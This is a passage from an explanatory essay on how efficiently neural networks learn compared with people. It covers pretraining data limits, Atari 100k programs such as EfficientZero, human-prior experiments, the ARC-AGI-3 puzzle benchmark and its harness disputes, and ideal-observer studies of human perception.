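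Computation is the more immediate obstacle. Baron and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a second model becomes worthwhile once the budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of different tokens available. This threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens. For 15 trillion tokens it would be about 1.5 × 10^29, roughly 4,000 times the computation needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model on that much text. The rule comes from datasets of 25 to 400 million tokens, so the estimate for 15 trillion is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that ensembles will help first where text is scarce, as in a small language or a specialised field, and only much later for a model trained on most of the web.

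Time is also a limit, because each adjustment to a network has to follow the previous one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that reaching the best result possible with unlimited computation can take an impractical number of consecutive adjustments. Adding chips makes each adjustment faster, but they must still happen in order. Training separate models avoids part of this problem because they can be trained at the same time.

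### Writing new text from old

Another approach is to have a model generate additional training text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They search the collection for pairs of related documents, such as two articles on the same subject, and train a model to generate the second from the first. The model then generates new documents based on the whole collection, and they train a fresh model on both the original and the new text.

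They compared this with repeating the original text and with using 20 times as much real text, keeping the amount of computation the same. The synthetic text provided up to 60% of the improvement that the additional real text did. Training used up to a trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is a much larger scale than the Slowrun's.

The synthetic documents can't contain any information about the world that wasn't already in the collection, but they bring out connections between the original documents. Ordinary training processes each document more or less separately and makes little use of these connections. Using synthetic text takes more computation, but it draws on information that ordinary training leaves unused, as one would expect if ordinary training is far from the information limit.

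### What an ideal learner might need

Jeon and Van Roy's theory of the ideal Bayesian learner indicates how the limit should behave. Suppose that predicting text with an error (loss above the minimum) of at most ε takes H(ε) units of information about the process that produces the text. The ideal learner's average error over the first T tokens then lies between ε and 2ε, for the ε at which H(ε)/T = ε.

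If a fixed number of unknown quantities determined the process, H would grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The removable error would then fall almost in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the text would nearly halve it. But in the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much text.

That could mean that networks learn wastefully, but language may also be hard for the ideal learner. Language contains many rare words, names and facts, and each improvement in prediction may require learning more of them than the last. If halving the error takes about 3.3 times as much information, the ideal learner's error falls with the same exponent, 0.366, that Besiroglu and colleagues found for networks.

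Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the data exponent from two properties of the text. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^b. The next token also becomes more predictable with more context, and after n tokens the uncertainty that further context could still remove shrinks as 1/n^g. With D tokens of text, random variation hides any connection weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore use context only up to about D^(1/(2b)) tokens away, which leaves a removable error proportional to D^(−g/(2b)). They measured b and g on two collections of text, and the formula closely matched the exponents of networks they trained on each.

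This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better recipes reduced the amount of text needed without much change in the exponent. The argument doesn't show that the exponent is a limit for every learner, because it assumes that a learner has to detect each connection in the raw counts of token pairs. A learner who already knew a good deal about grammar or the world could recognise a connection from far fewer examples.

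### People at the same task

In 1951 Shannon measured how well people predict text. He showed a volunteer part of a passage and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. With the previous 100 letters in view, the first guess was correct 80% of the time. An identical guesser could reconstruct the passage from the list of how many guesses each letter took, so the passage can't contain more information than the list does. From this he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead, which reveals their probabilities more directly, and got an estimate of about 1.3 bits.

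A token is about four characters long, so these figures can be roughly compared with those for models. The corrected law puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, which is 2.8 bits per token or about 0.7 bits per character, well below what people achieved in the betting experiment. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) directly compared people and models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. People guessed the next token of web text correctly 29% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, did so 49% of the time. The participants had little practice and often had to guess awkward fragments of words, but even a model with 125 million parameters beat nearly all of them.

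GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so we can infer little about sample efficiency from its victory. The Slowrun models are a fairer comparison, because 100 million tokens is somewhat less than the number of words a child may hear by age 12. The best loss Mandal and colleagues report, 2.987, is equivalent to about one bit per character, which is slightly better than Cover and King's volunteers did. The comparison is rough, because the texts were different and Shannon's alphabet had no capitals or punctuation. Still, it suggests that a network can learn from a childhood's worth of words to predict text about as well as an adult does.

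Predicting the next word is evidently a poor measure of what people learn from language. The same ensemble got 49% of the questions right on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science where guessing would get about 25%.

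## Two hours of Atari: how much of human speed is prior knowledge

Learning to play a game differs from learning to predict text because the learner's choices determine what data it gets. Atari 100k, a set of 26 games for a 1970s console, is the usual test of how little play a program needs to learn. The program starts from scratch, sees only the screen and the score, and can choose a button or joystick direction 100,000 times per game. Each choice lasts four frames, so the program gets 1.85 hours of play per game, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

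The human scores come from a professional games tester who played for DeepMind's work on DQN, a 2015 program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) says that the human player got to know each game under the same limit on play. Researchers convert every score with a formula that Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as a percentage:

(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

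Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0 and the tester gets 1. For Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester. Clearing one wall is worth 448 points, so a program's scaled score can be far above 1.

DQN reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on these 26 games, but it needed 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160 from two hours of play. It was the first program to beat the tester on both measures with so little data.

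### The games people still win

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. (Its scores for individual games give 2.68 and 1.23, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix contribute almost half of the total from which the mean is calculated. The program beats the tester on 15 of the 26 games, only one more than its predecessor.

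| Game | Random play | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Best other program in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 414.1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 1,887 | 6,615 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 2,008 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 882 |

The tester also wins Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Frostbite, Hero and Seaquest. Other programs in the comparison beat the tester at Kangaroo and Chopper Command, which leaves nine games where no program beat the tester.

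In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point only on reaching the far side. Neither random play nor EfficientZero V2 ever got across. In Private Eye, a detective has to explore a town and can go a long time without a reward. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes failures of this kind mainly to missing priors. A person who sees a chicken and a road can guess the aim, but the program has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn how to get another. This explanation fits Ms. Pac-Man less well, because the player scores for nearly every dot eaten. The program gets plenty of feedback there, and may instead struggle to plan a route far enough ahead.

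Programs that start from scratch have improved little on this test since 2024. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the outputs of five copies of an earlier program, BBF. This raised the mean of the middle half of the scores, which they report because a few easy games inflate the ordinary mean, from 0.84 to 0.96, using eight times the computation. A similar calculation from EfficientZero V2's average score on each game gives about 1.26, although Feigenbaum and colleagues trained less on each step of play than BBF's best version does. Two other 2026 programs have ordinary means of 0.93, in *NASDAQ*, and 1.10, in *Mixture-of-World Models*, which uses one network for all the games.

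### How computation replaces play

EfficientZero V2 begins by playing badly and storing the screen, the button pressed, any reward and the next screen at each step. It trains one network to reduce a screen to a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and a button, and predicts the next list and the reward. The program checks the prediction against the next stored screen, so it learns from every step, including the many that bring no reward.

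The second network now works as a simulator of the game, which researchers call a world model. Before pressing a real button, the program picks some candidates and imagines what would follow each. It repeatedly drops the less promising half and spends more imagined play on the rest. The value of an imagined sequence of H steps is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V

Each r is a predicted reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V is another network's estimate of the rewards after the last imagined step. One more network learns to suggest the buttons that scored best in the search, so later searches start from better candidates.

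Replay lets the program learn more from old steps. A step from the first ten minutes accurately records how the game works, but the rewards that followed it reflect how badly the program was playing. So the program searches again from the old screen with its current networks and trains on the new estimate. Wang and colleagues use the actual rewards early in training and for the newest steps, because a poor simulator's errors accumulate over an imagined sequence.

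As with AlphaZero, all of this uses computation to work out the consequences of information the program already has, and adds no new information about the game. A simulator trained on play without any rewards has no basis for predicting one, which is probably what went wrong in Freeway.

The Dreamer programs practise inside a world model without searching before each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a designed sequence of easier tasks. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find diamonds, while DreamerV3 found its first within 100 million steps, or up to about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

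*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned to get diamonds without playing the real game. Its designers first trained a model to predict what happens next in 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The program then practised inside the model, with rewards based on labels for events in the recordings. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI program that learned from 100 times as much data. In a separate test, only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, and the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

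Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work. But the players' 20 minutes don't include the time they spent becoming experienced.

### Whether imagined games count

AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Suppose it had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules, and had played the rest in its own simulator. By the usual definition of sample efficiency, its data requirement would fall from 40 million games to 100. Byrnes argues that the 40 million would still be an important fact about how such a system learns. People who play chess in their heads, or go over something that happened yesterday, are mostly not paying attention to their senses, so mental practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it. In Byrnes's view, imagined play and replay are useful to engineers who are short of data but somewhat irrelevant when comparing people with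 machines.

Another commenter asked whether people might run simulations unconsciously, orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes found this implausible but gave no reasons. For chess, the simulations would have to be extremely fast, because 40 million games at one a minute, day and night, would take 76 years. The commenter also said that people plan in large chunks, such as "get to the station", while most world models advance one small action at a time. If so, a person could learn more from each imagined run and need fewer of them.

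Only real attempts matter for a robot that breaks when it falls over. But Byrnes is right to count imagined games too when asking whether the brain has a better learning procedure, because a learner that needs 40 million games, real or imagined, learns very little from each one.

### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much of people's speed comes from prior knowledge. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed its appearance to hide one kind of clue at a time, without changing the layout or the solution. A few versions changed the controls or the direction of gravity instead. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions except to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

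| Version | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| As with the background version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
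| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people did. With all visual clues hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, instead of about three. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, which suggests a typical person would have needed even longer than 20 minutes.

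Players still had a good deal of prior knowledge in this version. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They struggled with it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, but they don't report completion times for it.

As a check, they used a smaller game to train a program that seeks out surprising events. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

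The experiment shows that people learn this game quickly largely because they already know what its pictures mean. It provides much less evidence about the human learning algorithm, the procedure that turns new experience into knowledge. Even an ideal learner would slow down if the screen no longer showed which blocks mattered, because it would have to find out by trial and error.

A large gap between people and the program also remains unexplained. On the smaller game in its original form, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. At the same rate, 20 minutes on the harder game comes to roughly 60,000 presses, so even without their visual priors, people used far fewer actions there than the program did on the easier game. People's remaining knowledge, a better learning algorithm, or both could account for that. The program was also a 2017 design that did none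 of the planning that EfficientZero does.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden in the empty space, because reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building the knowledge in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach and gave a program some of the knowledge people have. They collected 90 simple games, each with four to six levels, and had 300 people play six games each. Every object was a plain coloured block, so its appearance gave no hint of its purpose. People usually finished a game within about 1,000 actions.

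Their program, EMPA, starts by assuming that a game consists of objects of various types. Some types move on their own, chase other objects or flee from them. When two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other, and the player wins or loses when no objects of a certain type are left. With ten types of object, these assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA treats them all as equally likely at first, so identifying one takes about 125 bits.

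It uses Bayes' rule to narrow down the possible sets of rules, according to how well each explains what has happened so far. To learn more, it brings together objects of types it hasn't yet seen touch. It plans by simulating the most probable rules and searching for a sequence of actions that wins, with extra credit for intermediate goals such as getting closer to a key.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying the fraction of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two-thirds. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. This DQN typically touched a deadly object hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid it, while people and EMPA needed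 a handful of contacts.

EMPA needed deliberate exploration and planning as well as knowledge about objects. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with random actions, or removed parts of its planning, it failed on many games about as often as the improved DQN. So with the right assumptions and good planning, ordinary Bayesian updating can match human speed on these games, though that doesn't prove people learn this way.

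EMPA also had a big advantage. It received a list of objects, positions and collisions instead of a picture. Its hypotheses were written in a restricted form of the language the games were written in, so the true rules were almost always among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might work less well where the program's assumptions fit the world less closely.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued from the two experiments that the human learning algorithm is probably much like known ones, because people learn unimpressively without their priors and a known algorithm, EMPA, matches them when given similar priors. Another commenter objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so it can't show that deep learning lacks nothing important. The objection is fair, since EMPA's success doesn't show whether a neural network could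 acquire such priors and use them as effectively.

### Priors from pretraining

Pretrained language models offer a way to test that. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write a program to play a game, look at a record of how the program played, and revise it, for up to 20 rounds. On all six Atari games they tried, the model's best score was higher than that of a standard reinforcement-learning method after 100,000 steps. On three, it was still higher after the reinforcement-learning method had taken 20 million steps.

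In Pong, one version of the program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed it to aim for where the ball would be five steps later and to position the paddle more precisely, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Total play up to that point was 25,312 steps. Like EMPA, though, the program received the positions of objects instead of a picture, and the model's training data almost certainly included text about Pong.

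*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) removes the first of these advantages. A larger model saw only the screen and wrote programs for 170 tasks in real-time games, with up to eight one-minute attempts at each. On average, it got 47.8% of the way to the goal, compared with 30.9% for a smaller model trained to press the buttons itself. Puzzle games without instructions are a stricter test of whether such a model can learn rules it hasn't already read about.

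## Unfamiliar puzzle games: AI passes the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs any particular one. The foundation accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes to finish an unfamiliar game.

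The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and there is no penalty for thinking time. Players know which actions are available but have to discover what those actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has found so far.

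The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the knowledge the games assume: objects persist, move and collide; shapes have insides and outsides; things fall and bounce; and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go", so players get none of the help that recognisable ladders and spikes gave people in Dubey and colleagues' game. To keep the games different, the designers treated two as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play finish a level less than once in 10,000 tries, except on some of the easy first levels.

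### The human testers

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. (The figure in the technical report is 486, across 414 candidate games.) Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt and a limit of 20 to 30 minutes per game. Participants received roughly $130 for taking part and $5 for each game they finished.

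The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten or so testers finished each one. Individual testers often failed, finishing 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this after finding a level where players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. A lucky tester could therefore set a baseline that skilled players couldn't reliably match. The median is less sensitive to luck, but it still leaves out everyone who got stuck. For the last level of the game that two people finished, the baseline is the larger of their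 two action counts.

### The score

If h is the baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the system scores (h/a)² for that level. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a program takes 20, 40, 25, 20 and 20 actions on the first five and never finishes the sixth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 64%, 100%, 100% and 0. With weights of 1 to 6, the game score is

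(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 21 = 59%

A program that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, so that strong levels can make up for one poor one. (The formula in the technical report would allow 132%, because it applies the cap before squaring.) But a program that completes only the first five levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%, for the game.

Squaring makes the score easy to misread. A system that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, which looks like failing three games out of four. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline, so a system that finishes every level scores at least 4%, and a score below 1% means that some levels were left unfinished.

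The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the launch that people and machines were scored on different scales. The 100% for people meant that somebody had finished each game, while the machines' scores measured squared efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the official game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. That estimate conflicts with Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

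The testers also had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for finishing a game, however many moves they took, and they were under time pressure. People in that position will often press a key to see what happens instead of thinking first. The models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they could reason before each move for as long as their settings allowed.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

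At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its chosen action to the game.

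| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The later standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the last column from ARC Prize's *Results*.

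The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies. When OpenAI examined it in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 screens, and some games last hundreds of moves. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

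Chollet accepted this kind of change. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer. The distinction matters because a tailor-made harness can contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

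Memory seems to matter more than the amount of thinking per move. In its provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this was 34 points higher than the same model's score at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the Astra score comparable to Sol's is 62.7%.

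The provider's harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the testers could also remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. However, it gives the model a more exact record than a person could keep in their head, and the testers had no paper. The choice of harness doesn't change whether Astra beat the average tester, because its 62.7% is already above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for that tester, and Astra was playing the harder private games.

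ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run at maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions even after models could finish the games, because it thought the models would have to explore much more. Instead it found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to use about as few actions as people do.

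Many capable models still score below the human baseline. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier tests in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the earlier tests, the player has to find the rule behind a few worked examples, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it has to produce its own examples. Some of the difference may come from the harness.

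### What the model wrote down

While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which Astra named by their colour numbers. Other notes list which cells to click for each effect and the rules Astra had worked out.

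The notes resemble the objects and rules EMPA used to represent a game, but Astra received only a grid of colours and had to identify the objects itself.

In a separate setup, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, extended it to handle combat and then moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

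### What the speed cost

The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, plus $5 if the person finishes. At the human success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per finished game, so the model cost roughly ten times as much.

ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the electricity that a tester's brain uses in a session, at 20 watts for 90 minutes, and got 0.6 cents. This isn't comparable to the $342, because the price of a model includes chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. The action count leaves out all the computation. EfficientZero also used extra computation to reduce real play, but it did so through imagined play, while Astra does its extra computation as it reads and reasons about the game.

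On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's harness and finished in less than a third of the time.

### The fewest possible actions

The technical report compares three action counts for a game: the shortest known solution for someone who already understands the rules, the best first attempt by any tester on each level, and the median baseline. It attributes the difference between the first two to exploration. None of the three is the limit for a player who starts without knowing the rules.

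Suppose a level is a corridor with the exit hidden at one end, and the player starts in the middle, ten steps from either end. The shortest solution is ten steps. A player who doesn't know where the exit is will find it in ten steps half the time, and otherwise will need thirty, ten to the wrong end and twenty back. The average is 20 steps, and no strategy can improve on it. But among ten testers, at least one will almost certainly guess right, so the best first attempt will take ten steps, the same as if the player had known where the exit was.

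The limit is therefore the lowest average number of actions that a player with a given prior could achieve. Calculating it for ARC-AGI-3 would require a prior over all the games the designers might have made. The rules are hard to learn quickly because each stays invisible until something triggers it. A player can't tell what happens when two blocks touch without bringing them together or having seen something similar before. The amount of data on the screen is unlikely to set the limit, since a grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can hold up to 16,384 bits, more than a hundred times what EMPA needed to identify a game.

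Half of the testers who finished a level matched or beat the median, so median human play was never a plausible limit. Astra might have found one short solution by luck, but luck should mostly cancel out over so many levels, so a player with Astra's prior can on average finish a level with about half the median number of actions or fewer. How many fewer is unknown, and comparing Astra with the median doesn't show whether it also beat the best testers.

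### What the model knew beforehand

Astra learns each game in context, from its notes and the record of the session. The result is good evidence that a network can learn a new task from less experience than a typical adult needs, even if its pretraining takes far more text than a child hears. This counters the suspicion that neural networks are inherently slow learners. It doesn't address Patel's point about dependable professional skills, because people finish most of these games in a few minutes and don't have to remember them the following week.

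Pretraining supplied much of the prior, and practice on similar puzzles may have supplied more. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

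That evidence is about Opus 5, and the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones. Even if developers did train Astra on thousands of similar games, it still had to work out the rules of each new one. But that training would have given it a prior that fitted the test very well, as practising on artificial languages did for McCoy and Griffiths' network. Chollet's 2019 definition is based on how efficiently a system learns given its prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score isn't adjusted for either.

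Some puzzles of this sort may not require web-scale pretraining. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, using open-source software that can run offline.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and no randomness. The lack of randomness makes them much easier to learn, because a key that moves a block once will do so again in the same situation, and one observation can be enough to learn what it does. Outside puzzle games, observations are often less reliable, so a learner needs more of them, as the player did in the guessing game when some of the answers were wrong.

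## People, chicks and mice measured against ideal and matched learners

In some laboratory tasks, the experimenter adds all the noise and decides which answers are possible. The ideal learner's prior is then the rules of the experiment, so researchers can program that learner and measure how far people fall short of it.

### Efficiency

Suppose an experimenter hides a faint blob in visual noise, like the static on an old television, and asks a person where it is. A program called the ideal observer receives the same image. It knows what the blob looks like and how the noise varies, and it picks the most probable location. If the blob is faint enough, it makes mistakes too. Vision researchers compare the contrasts at which the person and the program do equally well:

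efficiency = (contrast the ideal observer needs / contrast the person needs)²

The ratio is squared because averaging n noisy samples reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. A person who needs twice as much contrast as the ideal observer has an efficiency of 25%, which means they do as well as an ideal observer that sees a quarter of the samples.

People can use the information in a single image quite efficiently. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites earlier experiments in which people reached 83% efficiency at detecting a small increase in contrast and 50% at detecting symmetry. Several studies had also found people near-optimal at visual search, but *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* puts their average deviation from the optimum at 18.1%. These results measure how well people use the visual information in front of them, not how fast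 they learn.

Eckstein, Abbey and colleagues (2004), in *Perceptual learning through optimization of attentional weighting*, measured learning itself. People looked for a target that appeared in one of eight places, and got feedback after each choice. The target was one of four elongated blobs, which differed in orientation and in whether they were lighter or darker than the background. It stayed the same for four trials, then the computer drew a new one at random. On the first trial people had to look for all four blobs. After that, the feedback gave some evidence about which one to look for.

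People improved within the four trials, which took less than a minute, but their efficiency fell by 23.3% from the first trial to the fourth because the ideal learner improved more. Both improved a lot between the first trial and the second, so that early jump comes from the task. People's clearest failing was that they learned nothing on a trial that followed a wrong answer, even though they had just seen where the target was.

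*Contrast and stimulus information effects in rapid learning of a visual task* (Abbey, Pham and colleagues, 2008) used the same method and found overall efficiencies of about 10% to 25%. It also introduced learning efficiency, a person's improvement over a block as a share of the ideal learner's. A model that learns only from the trials it gets right explained most of the gap between how well people did and how much they had learned about the target.

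In *Learning motion* (Trenti, Barraza and Eckstein, 2010), each trial showed four patches of moving dots, one drifting in each of the four main directions. Three patches moved at a medium speed, and the observer had to say whether the fourth was faster or slower. The computer then showed where the odd patch had been. Its direction stayed the same for four trials, so an observer who worked out the direction could concentrate on the patch moving that way for the rest of those trials.

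The three observers, one of them an author, did 4,000 trials each. Their accuracy rose by 15 to 31% within a block, more than in the earlier experiments with blobs or faces. But they did worse relative to the ideal learner than in those experiments, and their efficiency fell by 76 to 87%. At a noise level where a person judged direction correctly about 75% of the time, the ideal learner could identify the direction with certainty after one trial. Trenti and colleagues suspect that the observers were limited by memory, because the dots had vanished by the time the feedback arrived. A model with a noisy memory fitted one observer well, and a model that also skipped the trials it got wrong fitted the other two.

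So the task with the largest improvement was also the one where people learned the smallest share of what they could have learned. Trenti and colleagues point to an experiment with faces in which people learned about as well as the ideal learner. The amount people learn over longer periods of practice varies widely too, as Fine and Jacobs found in *Comparing perceptual learning across tasks*, a review of 16 studies. Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, note that 105 practice trials can improve people's ability to identify particular faces, with the improvement still there a day later, while other tasks take much longer.

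People come somewhat closer to the ideal when adapting their movements. Burge, Ernst and Banks (2008), in *The statistical determinants of adaptation rate in human reaching*, studied how people correct their reach when what they see doesn't match where their hand is. They compared people with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Both adapted more slowly when the measurements were less certain, and faster when the error they had to correct varied more. But random shifts in the feedback slowed the filter and had no effect on people, who in that case learned faster than the model predicted.

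### Guessing how long things last

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked whether people make good use of a single observation from ordinary life. They gave 350 students short questions, such as how long a poem is if a friend quotes its fifth line, or how long an 18-year-old man will live. Each question had five versions with different numbers, and each student saw only one version.

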